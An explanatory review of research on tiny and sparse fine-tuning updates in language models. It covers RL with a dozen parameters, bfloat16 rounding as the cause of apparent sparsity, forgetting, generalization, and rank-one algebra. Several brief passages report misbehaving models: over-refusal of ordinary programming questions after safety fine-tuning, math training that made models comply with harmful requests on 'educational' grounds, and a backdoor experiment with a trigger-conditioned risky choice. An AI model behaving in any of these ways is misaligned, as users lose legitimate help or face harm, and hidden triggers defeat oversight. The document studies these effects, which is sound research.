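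In the best-known result, RL on 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%, and RL on 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more parameters because an example answer does not show which of its features matter, so the model has to fit the wording along with the reasoning. In RL, features that earn reward keep recurring across the model's attempts, and the effects of the others tend to cancel out. They acknowledge that the SFT examples were not written by the model itself, and that SFT on its own answers might behave differently.

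In a second experiment, they trained the same model with RL on 8,523 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | Full fine-tuning | Gain with 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 12.0 |
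| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 11.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 8.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 12.9 |

Training 196 parameters produced 87% of the average gain from full fine-tuning. The largest gains were on the AMC and AIME, but these tests are small, and the 27.5-point gain on the AMC is about 11 of 40 problems. The smallest gain was on GSM8K, where the model had little room to improve. Training 196 parameters instead of 13 helped most on Minerva Math, where the gain rose from 1.4 points to 11.4.

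An update of 196 numbers therefore improved performance on several kinds of problem that differed from its training set in source and difficulty. This is broader generalization than we would expect if small updates implied narrow behavior. But all the problems were mathematical, and Morris and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's compression to derive mathematical guarantees about generalization.

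Within the Qwen2.5 family, the absolute number of trained parameters needed to reach 95% of peak performance fell as the models grew. Training 16 parameters produced 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning in the 3-billion-parameter model, while training 13 produced 66% in the 7-billion-parameter model. This trend makes more sense if the mathematical skill is already in the model, and larger models have more of it. If the update had to contain the skill, a larger model would have no obvious reason to need a smaller update.

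### Selecting an ability the model already has

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights may already contain the knowledge needed to solve the problems, so that training only has to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. In their experiments, models with more trained parameters did tend to write longer answers.

The GSM8K baselines also suggest that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% in the experiment with the famous result, but 88.2% in the comparison of six benchmarks, which took its baseline figures from another team. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, October 2026) reports 90.9% for the same untrained model, and a gain of at most 0.4 points from training one to four TinyLoRA parameters. The gain from 76% to 91% therefore depends heavily on how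 the test is run, and much of it may come from presenting answers in a form that the test accepts. The gains on the five harder benchmarks are open to the same doubt, because *How Low Can You Go* reports higher untrained scores on all of them too. On Minerva Math, its untrained score of 40.1% is higher than both the 25.7% before training and the 38.6% after full fine-tuning in the six-benchmark comparison.

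Kulkarni and colleagues did 2,098 training runs on ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Besides RL, they used a method called LlMBO, which searches for good values of the few trained parameters. It tries a combination of values, counts how many problems the model solves, fits a statistical model to the results so far, and uses that to choose the next combination. With one to four parameters, LlMBO matched or beat RL on most models with about 30% of the compute. Beyond about eight parameters its advantage faded, and at 64 and 256 it did worse than RL on average.

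They also tested each model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unlikely token can lead to a wrong answer. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training, solved 64.9% of the GSM8K problems with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. RL on 256 parameters raised the sampled score by 15.6 points but the greedy score by only 0.2. On MATH-500, it raised the sampled score from 43.5% to 60.4%, still below the model's greedy score of 64.0% before RL.

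So the tiny update probably helped this model mostly by making its sampled answers more like the ones that were already most likely. A much larger adapter, with 81 million parameters, raised the sampled score on MATH-500 to 72.0%, well above the untrained model's greedy score, which suggests that the extra parameters did more than make the model's answers more consistent.

The most extreme gain came from LlMBO, which trained only two parameters and raised the greedy GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.5% to 68.8%. Part of the gain came from stopping a repetition loop that the untrained model often fell into at the end of an answer. Two parameters can be enough to suppress a fault that spoils answers to many different problems, even though they can't store much arithmetic.

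On this reading, an update's size measures how hard an ability is to pick out, not how widely it applies. Changing two parameters might lead a model to finish its answers properly on every subject, or to recite the solutions to a few remembered problems. Only testing the model on other inputs can distinguish these cases.

### How much depends on Qwen

The second possibility is a concern because several researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included problems like those in the benchmarks. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, against 74% for a Qwen model of the same size. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved, but with about 500 it reached 85%.

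The results for other model families in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments are weaker still. With up to four parameters, RL improved the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on the two main benchmarks, and LlMBO improved them by at most 2.7. The models had plenty of room to improve, since their sampled GSM8K scores before training were 14.5%, 8.5% and 1.5%. A poor training method is unlikely to explain the small gains, because two very different methods both produced them, although LlMBO searched only the range of values that RL could have reached.

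If Qwen had already memorized particular benchmark problems, a tiny update could help it recall them, but the gain would vanish on new ones. If it had only trained on many similar problems, it could have acquired a general skill that the update brings out on new problems too. All six benchmarks are older than the Qwen2.5 models, which were released in September 2024, so the TinyLoRA scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the experiment with problems written after the models' release would be a better test.

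Training one to four parameters did not raise DeepSeek-Math-7B's sampled scores on GSM8K or MATH-500, even though the model had extra pretraining on mathematical text. Such pretraining therefore does not seem to be enough. Something more specific to Qwen must matter, perhaps the kind of problems in its training data or some feature of its architecture.

Pretraining exposure is a much weaker objection to the rank-1 result. Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its first RL experiments because Qwen's pretraining data makes it hard to tell what a model learned from RL, and rank-1 updates still matched full fine-tuning. The evidence that a few million parameters suffice for this kind of RL is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a dozen parameters suffice comes almost entirely from one family of models.

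### When a higher rank makes training fail

If a small update merely restricted what a model could learn, raising the rank should help or at worst make no difference. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found a case where it ruined training. They trained the pretrained Qwen3-8B by RL on 5,399 difficult math problems, changing only the rank of the adapter:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
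|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank, reached 77.3% in the same setup, so the size of the update alone cannot explain the collapse. Larger batches made the collapse worse. At rank 64, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 8.7% when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, and a second random seed gave nearly the same figures. Letting the model make more attempts at each problem did not fix the collapse at rank 256 either.

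The nominal rank was also a poor guide to the update that training produced. Kazakov and Javat computed an effective rank, which counts an update's directions according to how much of the change lies along each. It was about 18 at rank 256, compared with 14 at rank 64 and 5 at rank 8. The failed rank-256 adapter thus used a small fraction of its available directions, but still slightly more directions than the rank-64 adapter, which worked.

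The ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to high-rank adapters, which let training satisfy the reward through degenerate solutions that bypass coherent reasoning. The full paper more cautiously attributes it to the combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. That caution seems right, because Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model at high rank without collapse. It tuned the learning rate for each setting, whereas Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks and concede that separate tuning could change the rank at which collapse begins. The collapse looks like a failure of optimization, so it is weak evidence of how much the task requires the model to learn.

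Two other adapters, DoRA and QuanTA, avoided the collapse. DoRA adjusts the direction of each column of a matrix separately from its length, and QuanTA builds a high-rank update from a chain of small tensors. Both trained less than 0.6% of the parameters and reached 84.0% in the first run. Over three runs, however, DoRA averaged 74.4% and QuanTA 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for full fine-tuning, and scores varied far more between runs than between these methods.

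Low-rank training did less well outside mathematics. On a set of logic puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning and 20.6% for QuanTA. This was a single run, but it suggests that the math results may not hold for reasoning in general. The base model mattered more than the adapter. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% on the difficult math problems with every adapter tried. Kazakov and Javat suggest that this is because Qwen3 was pretrained on more than twice as much data, but they note that the models also differ in architecture and in the kind of data.

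### Training refusal with rank-1 adapters

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, but low-rank adapters can also train refusal. Training models to reason at length often makes them less safe. Later safety training tends to damage their reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether a smaller update would avoid this damage. They used SFT on harmful requests to train three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each example answer was the short thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal.

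They compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers. For safety, they used the 310 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, with another model judging whether each answer was safe, and a second benchmark covering 14 kinds of harm. For reasoning, they used AIME 2024, a set of hard science questions called GPQA, and two programming benchmarks. They present the scores as plots, with one point for each stage of training:

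| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | Low | High |
| After full fine-tuning | High | Clearly reduced |
| After rank-1 LoRA | About as high as with full fine-tuning | Close to the original |

The pattern held for all three models and both safety benchmarks. LoRA slightly lowered some scores, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. In the largest model, adapting one of the three feed-forward matrices in only 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapting it in all 48. Adapting the middle layers gave the best results.

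Full fine-tuning produced a much larger update for about the same safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured its stable rank,

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²

where ‖ΔW‖ is the norm of the update and σ₁ is the strength of its largest single direction. A rank-1 update has a stable rank of exactly 1. With full fine-tuning, the figure was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. An update's rank is therefore a poor guide to how much a behavior requires, since the same training data and a similar level of refusal went with ranks that differed by a factor of dozens.

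To explain the better reasoning scores, they analyze a simple linear model that first learns a base task and then a new one, where the two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Full fine-tuning learns the new task but overwrites the base task. If the new task needs rank s and the adapter has rank r, at least as large as s, then

loss on the base task ≤ C · (r − s) / D, plus a negligible term

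where C is a constant and D is the stable rank of the base task. Surplus rank does damage, but less of it when the base task is spread over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman take reasoning to be such a task and refusal to need very few directions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ordinary instruction following. That fits the theory if instruction following is spread over fewer directions, which they find plausible but did not measure.

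Models with rank-1 adapters refused harmful requests from a separate collection, which is encouraging evidence that the training generalized beyond its examples. The evidence is incomplete because the study did not test jailbreaks, on the grounds that stopping them usually takes more than safety training.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that a larger update can affect behavior more broadly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming questions, which they should have answered, unless the test supplied the opening words of an answer. But full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same learning rate, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models may therefore have refused too much because their learning rate was too high.

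## Why reinforcement learning appears to change few weights

Ordinary RL doesn't limit the size of the update or which weights can change, yet comparing the model's files before and after training usually shows that most of the stored numbers are the same. Later work has traced much of this sparsity to the number format in which the files store the weights, so it is not a reliable measure of how much RL teaches.

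### Comparing models before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published versions of ten models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changes were spread about evenly across layers and matrices, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In the four models whose rank the team reports, the updates averaged over 99% of the maximum possible rank.

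The study uses "RL" loosely to include DPO and related preference methods, which train a model on a fixed set of answers instead of ones it has just written. Developers trained six of the ten models with these methods, including the two with the highest figures, 96.0% and 95.2%. The four models trained with RL in the strict sense range from 68.5% to 86.0%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the training from the same starting model with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The repeated runs reproduced 94.0% and 90.5% of the original runs' final weights, respectively, and scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on tests. All the weights matched when differences of up to 0.0001 were ignored,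 which is a loose standard for weights that are typically around 0.01.

Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

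The team varied the training to find the cause. Removing the penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to the original made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged, against 69.8% with the penalty). The kind of training answers mattered much more. SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. If a model already assigns an answer high probability, training on it changes the weights little. So even in the original study, sparsity depended more on the data than on whether the method was SFT or RL. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a math model in which SFT had left 60% of the weights unchanged.

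### How rounding hides small changes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, treat the sparsity as a surface effect with three contributing causes. First, each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers these small changes away from the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. Third, the storage format rounds off the smallest changes, so many weights that training has changed appear unchanged.

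The format is bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number and is standard for large models. Only seven of the bits record the digits, so there are just 128 possible values between one power of two and the next, and the gaps between values grow with the size of the number. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, work out the consequence. A stored weight w moves only if the change Δw satisfies roughly

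|Δw| > |w| / 256

RL steps are usually far too small to change a weight stored in bfloat16. The standard optimizer, Adam, rescales each weight's gradient so that the step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, and rates above about 0.000005 made their RL runs unstable. In the models they examined, the median weight had a magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018, so a typical step was 13 to 23 times too small to change it. About 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though nearly all the gradients (about 99%) were nonzero.

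Take a weight of 0.02 and steps of one millionth. The nearest bfloat16 value is 0.0200195 and the next one up is 0.0201416. The weight rounds up only once it passes the midpoint, 0.000061 away. (The rule of thumb gives 0.000078, because the exact threshold depends on where the weight lies between two powers of two.) The outcome depends on whether the training software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weight, which is precise enough to record every step:

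| Upward steps taken | Weight stored only in bfloat16 | 32-bit master copy | Master copy rounded to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200205 | 0.0200195 |
| 61 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200805 | 0.0200195 |
| 62 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200815 | 0.0201416 |
| 1,000 | 0.0200195 | 0.0210195 | 0.0209961 |

Without the master copy, every step rounds back to the starting value, so a thousand steps that should have raised the weight by 5% leave it unchanged. With the master copy, the steps add up, and the rounded weight first changes at step 62. It changes in only 8 of the 1,000 steps, so it is unchanged in 99.2% of step-by-step comparisons but differs between the first and last files. This is why Miahi and Belilovsky's per-step figure of 99% is higher than the figures for whole training runs.

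The example assumes that every step goes in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically drift only about 32 millionths after 1,000 steps, and its rounded value would usually still look unchanged. RL may be closer to this case than SFT is. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the direction of each new gradient matched the running average of earlier ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement was 0.997 in SFT and almost exactly zero in RL.

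If rounding hides the changes, more precise storage should reveal them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training entirely in 32-bit numbers, and the sparsity disappeared while the models performed identically. Zhu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate, so that more steps would be large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes a 32-bit update that can be nearly dense when the bfloat16 version is about 99% sparse. The effect also occurs outside RL. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training directly in bfloat16 needs larger learning rates to make up for the steps that rounding suppresses.

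Zhu and colleagues argue that the number format amplifies the sparsity but does not cause RL's underlying bias toward certain weights. The RL software they used accumulates gradients in 32 bits, and they think rounding could not produce such a consistent pattern unless RL already favored some weights over others. This is compatible with Miahi and Belilovsky's account, in which the format sets a minimum size for an update to change a weight, and RL's updates to most weights are too small to reach it.

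#### Why the counts vary

The original figure is partly a result of how Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so this test missed some real changes. Those small weights are also the most likely to change. Zhu and colleagues scaled the tolerance to the size of each weight and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

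Wu and colleagues applied the looser method, a fixed tolerance, to two RL-trained models that have also been measured by the stricter one. In DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, 53.8% of the weights count as unchanged under the stricter method and 77.4% under the looser one. For DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, the figures are 45.5% and 70.3%. RL changes fewer stored weights than SFT by either method, but the size of the gap depends on which is used.

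Sparsity also depends on how long training lasts. Wu and colleagues followed models with 1 and 4 billion parameters through training with PPO, a common RL algorithm, and the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, it fell at first and then leveled off at around 80%. The lowest shares that Zhu and colleagues list for RL, 38.4% and 36.3%, come from two versions of a model trained for unusually long on a mixture of subjects. An update may therefore be highly sparse just because the training run was short.

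The optimizer makes an even larger difference. In *Do We Need Adam?*, RL with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, changed 8.7% of the weights of Qwen3-8B. Plain gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale the gradients, changed about 0.01%, and its update had an average rank of 26% of the maximum, compared with 88% for AdamW. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the AdamW model averaged 69.5% on six benchmarks and the SGD model averaged 70.0%. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since it fell by a factor of several hundred with almost no effect on the average score.

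### The same weights, changed in different directions

Rounding alone does not obviously explain why different runs change overlapping sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

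Wu and colleagues, however, found that the updates of separate RL runs were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. They measured cosine similarity,

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (ΔW₁ · ΔW₂) / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The two findings are compatible because overlap records only which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on whether they went up or down. Suppose two runs change the same two weights, one by (+1, +1) and the other by (+1, −1). The overlap is complete and the cosine similarity is zero. Across millions of weights, the similarity will be close to zero whenever the signs agree no more often than coin tosses, however large the overlap is.

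Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a reason why runs might share locations but not directions. For each weight, they compute

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(answer) / ∂wᵢ)²

over answers that the model writes itself. This is the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to the weight. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ for that weight obeys

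|gᵢ| ≤ S · √Fᵢ

where, in RL, S is larger the more the rewards vary between answers to the same prompt. Fᵢ depends only on the model and the prompts. It therefore limits how strongly any reward can push on a weight, but says nothing about the direction of the push, which depends on the reward and on the answers the model happened to write.

Zhang and colleagues tested their gradient bound on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the weights with the largest gradients, against 1% by chance. Training only the top 0.1%, chosen before training began, achieved 85% of the gain from training all the weights, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. But the bound applies to the gradient at a single step, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended the analysis to accumulated changes or optimizer behavior. Adam's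 rescaling can turn a small gradient into a step of ordinary size, so the bound fits the extreme sparsity under SGD better than the sparsity under Adam.

Rounding could also produce some of the overlap. Updates to small weights pass the threshold most easily in every run, so two runs would share many changed weights even if their updates had nothing else in common. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were overrepresented among the changed ones. To show that the structure of the pretrained model matters, they rotated some of its matrices without changing its outputs. In the rotated layers, the overlap with a run on the unrotated model fell to chance. They take this as strong causal evidence for their account, but rotation also changes which entries are small, so rounding alone might produce the same result. Repeating the test on 32-bit weights would help separate the two explanations.

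RL doesn't seem to need one particular set of weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights in three models on two kinds of task, and matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. The random selections had almost no weights in common. Zhang and colleagues agree that more than one subset can support learning, but they found that random selections did much worse than selections of the same size with high Fisher values, so it is unclear how generally the random method works.

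When Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, every standard method left the RL pair worse at grade-school mathematics than the two original models were on average. The same methods improved the SFT pair. If sparse RL updates worked like separate modules, each adding a skill in its own part of the network, averaging should have combined the two RL models fairly well. Instead, the updates seem to have depended on exact combinations of weights that averaging destroys, even though RL had left most of the stored values unchanged.

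### Forgetting follows the outputs, not the weights

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do. This forgetting is relevant to whether small updates generalize narrowly, because it is a change in behavior on inputs unlike the training data. If changing fewer weights confined the effects of training to fewer situations, sparse updates should cause less forgetting. RL does cause less forgetting than SFT, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the sparsity of its updates might be the reason.

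Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation against several others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success. RL left earlier abilities nearly intact, while SFT substantially weakened them in reaching similar scores. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

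To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers switched to a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any odd label as correct for an odd digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how well a curve fitted to each measure predicts forgetting, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

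| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original outputs to the new ones | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Largest effect of the weight change in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, with sensitive weights counted more | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The best predictor was

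average over prompts of Σ p₀(answer) · log [ p₀(answer) / p(answer) ]

where p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and p is the fine-tuned model's. The prompts come only from the new task, so the measure predicts damage to other tasks without looking at them. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did. Sparsity and rank couldn't serve as predictors, since the 32-bit updates were all dense and full-rank.

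The evidence is weaker for language models, where KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues compared KL divergence with weight-based measures only in the small image network. They also do not know how a larger shift on the new task harms performance on the old ones.

RL shifts a model's output probabilities less than SFT does because it reinforces correct methods in proportion to how often the model already uses them. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of its attempts and by method B in 5%, and fails in the other 35%. In the ideal case, RL that rewards correct answers raises A to about 92% and B to about 8%. SFT on examples that all use method B would push B toward 100%. Both models end up always correct, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.6 bits with RL and 4.3 bits with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove,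 under simplifying assumptions, that of all the distributions that always succeed, this kind of RL reaches the one closest to the original.

RL's advantage in forgetting less comes from the answers the model learns from, and SFT can have it too. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model also matched RL. An RL method that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as one that also used its mistakes. Training on answers close to the model's own therefore explains both the limited forgetting and, together with rounding, the sparsity, so neither has to cause the other.

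### How RL and SFT perform on unfamiliar tasks

Most comparisons have found that RL carries over to new tasks better than SFT, the opposite of what we would expect if sparse updates meant narrow behavior. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) summarizes the best-known comparison, in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. SFT tended to memorize its training data and struggled with unfamiliar data, while RL generalized better. Other teams have reported the same for document classification, medical questions and translation into languages missing from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) adds that RL handles new combinations of familiar parts better because it avoids copying combinations that were frequent in training.

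RL's advantage over SFT can be large even after very narrow training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single task and then tested it on a wider set. All three training recipes that included SFT lowered the model's score, and all three that used only RL raised it. But much of the drop after SFT came from gibberish answers, which were scored as zero. SFT had tied the model to one answer format, so it failed on tests that required others.

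Some of RL's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar tasks comes from better performance overall. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning in Large-Scale* (2026) reproduced a comparison of robot-control models in which RL succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar scenes and SFT in 55%. In familiar scenes the rates were 94% and 78%, so most of the 20-point gap was already present there. The reproduced RL models used LoRA adapters, so their low-rank updates also worked in many scenes outside their training.

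In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT does not always generalize poorly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 math problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at math, barely better at other subjects, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies often stopped training at about this point. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions.

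The result depended heavily on the data and the base model. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long worked solutions to a simple number game raised it to 43.8%, apparently because the model had learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Weaker models trained on the same kind of data often copied the length of the solutions without improving. The math training also had a broad, unwanted effect, making models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

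Comparisons of SFT and RL rarely hold the training answers constant. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses the same base models and 47,000 math problems for both, but even there the SFT models learn from a stronger model's complete solutions, while the RL models learn from their own attempts and the correct final answers. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tests the role of data directly in models that process both images and text. Removing the hardest examples before SFT was enough to make it generalize better than RL.

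RL's performance on unfamiliar tasks is evidence against the idea that sparse updates produce narrow behavior. But it does not show that sparsity makes behavior broad, because SFT, which usually changes most of the stored weights, can also generalize widely with the right data, training length and base model.

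## How a small update acts on many inputs or on few

Rank and sparsity limit what kind of change an update can make to a layer's output, but not how many inputs produce a changed output. The algebra is simplest for a rank-one update.

### The algebra of a rank-one update

A layer multiplies its weight matrix W by an input vector x, a list of numbers that represents one token in its context. A rank-one update adds to W the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ, so the layer now computes

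(W + b·aᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

where a·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The output always shifts along the same direction, b. The dot product determines how far it shifts, and this number can be large for a few inputs and zero for the rest, or much the same for all of them. An update of rank r consists of r such pairs and shifts the output by

(a₁·x)b₁ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

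So rank limits the directions in which the output can move, not the number of inputs for which it moves.

A low-rank update has no effect on many possible inputs. If x has 4,096 entries, the inputs for which a·x is exactly zero fill a 4,095-dimensional space. But the inputs a network actually receives are not spread evenly over all directions, and they may all lie outside that space.

The inputs (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share a large first entry and differ only in the small ones. The table shows how far the output moves for each input under three choices of *a*.

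| a | Push for (10, 1, 0) | Push for (10, 0, 1) | Norm of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.05, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The norm of a rank-one update is the norm of a times the norm of b. With the same b, the update in the first row affects both inputs but has a tenth of the norm of the update in the second row, which affects only one. The third row shows the smallest a that pushes the first input by 1 without affecting the second, and the resulting update still has about seven times the norm of the one in the first row.

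This result depends on the large entry that the inputs share. Without it, the inputs would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The broad update, which pushes both by 1, would then be a = (0, 1, 1), with a norm of 1.41. This is larger than the norm of 1 needed to push only the first.

The same holds for any set of inputs with a common part. Write each input as x = m + u, where m is the part they all share and u is the part peculiar to that input. Then

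a·x = a·m + a·u

If m is large, a short vector a that points along m makes the first term substantial and the second negligible. The update then adds nearly the same vector, (a·m)b, for every input. This amounts to steering, which shifts a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. For the update to act on only some inputs, a has to match what distinguishes them and cancel the part that all inputs share.

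The algebra covers only the output of one layer. A change to that output can have no effect on later layers, or an effect that depends on the rest of the prompt, so an update that changes the output on every input need not produce the same behavior everywhere. The algebra also doesn't show which kind of vector training will produce.

### Adapters that add nearly the same vector everywhere

In several experiments, training found something close to a constant push. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which a fine-tuned model applies what it has learned to prompts quite unlike its training data. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on four kinds of task:

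- **Risk.** The model learns always to pick the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without being told which is which. The test is whether it describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.
- **Functions.** The model learns to predict the outputs of a function hidden behind a codename, such as 3x + 2. The test is whether it can describe the function in words or code.
- **Locations.** The model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities. The test is whether it can name the city and answer questions about it.
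- **Backdoor.** The model learns to choose riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.

The adapters had rank 64, so they could have pushed the output in 64 independent directions. To see how many of these directions an adapter used, Wang and colleagues trained one on a single feed-forward layer. They recorded the vectors it added to that layer's output for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. In the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter pushed the output along nearly the same line for both texts.

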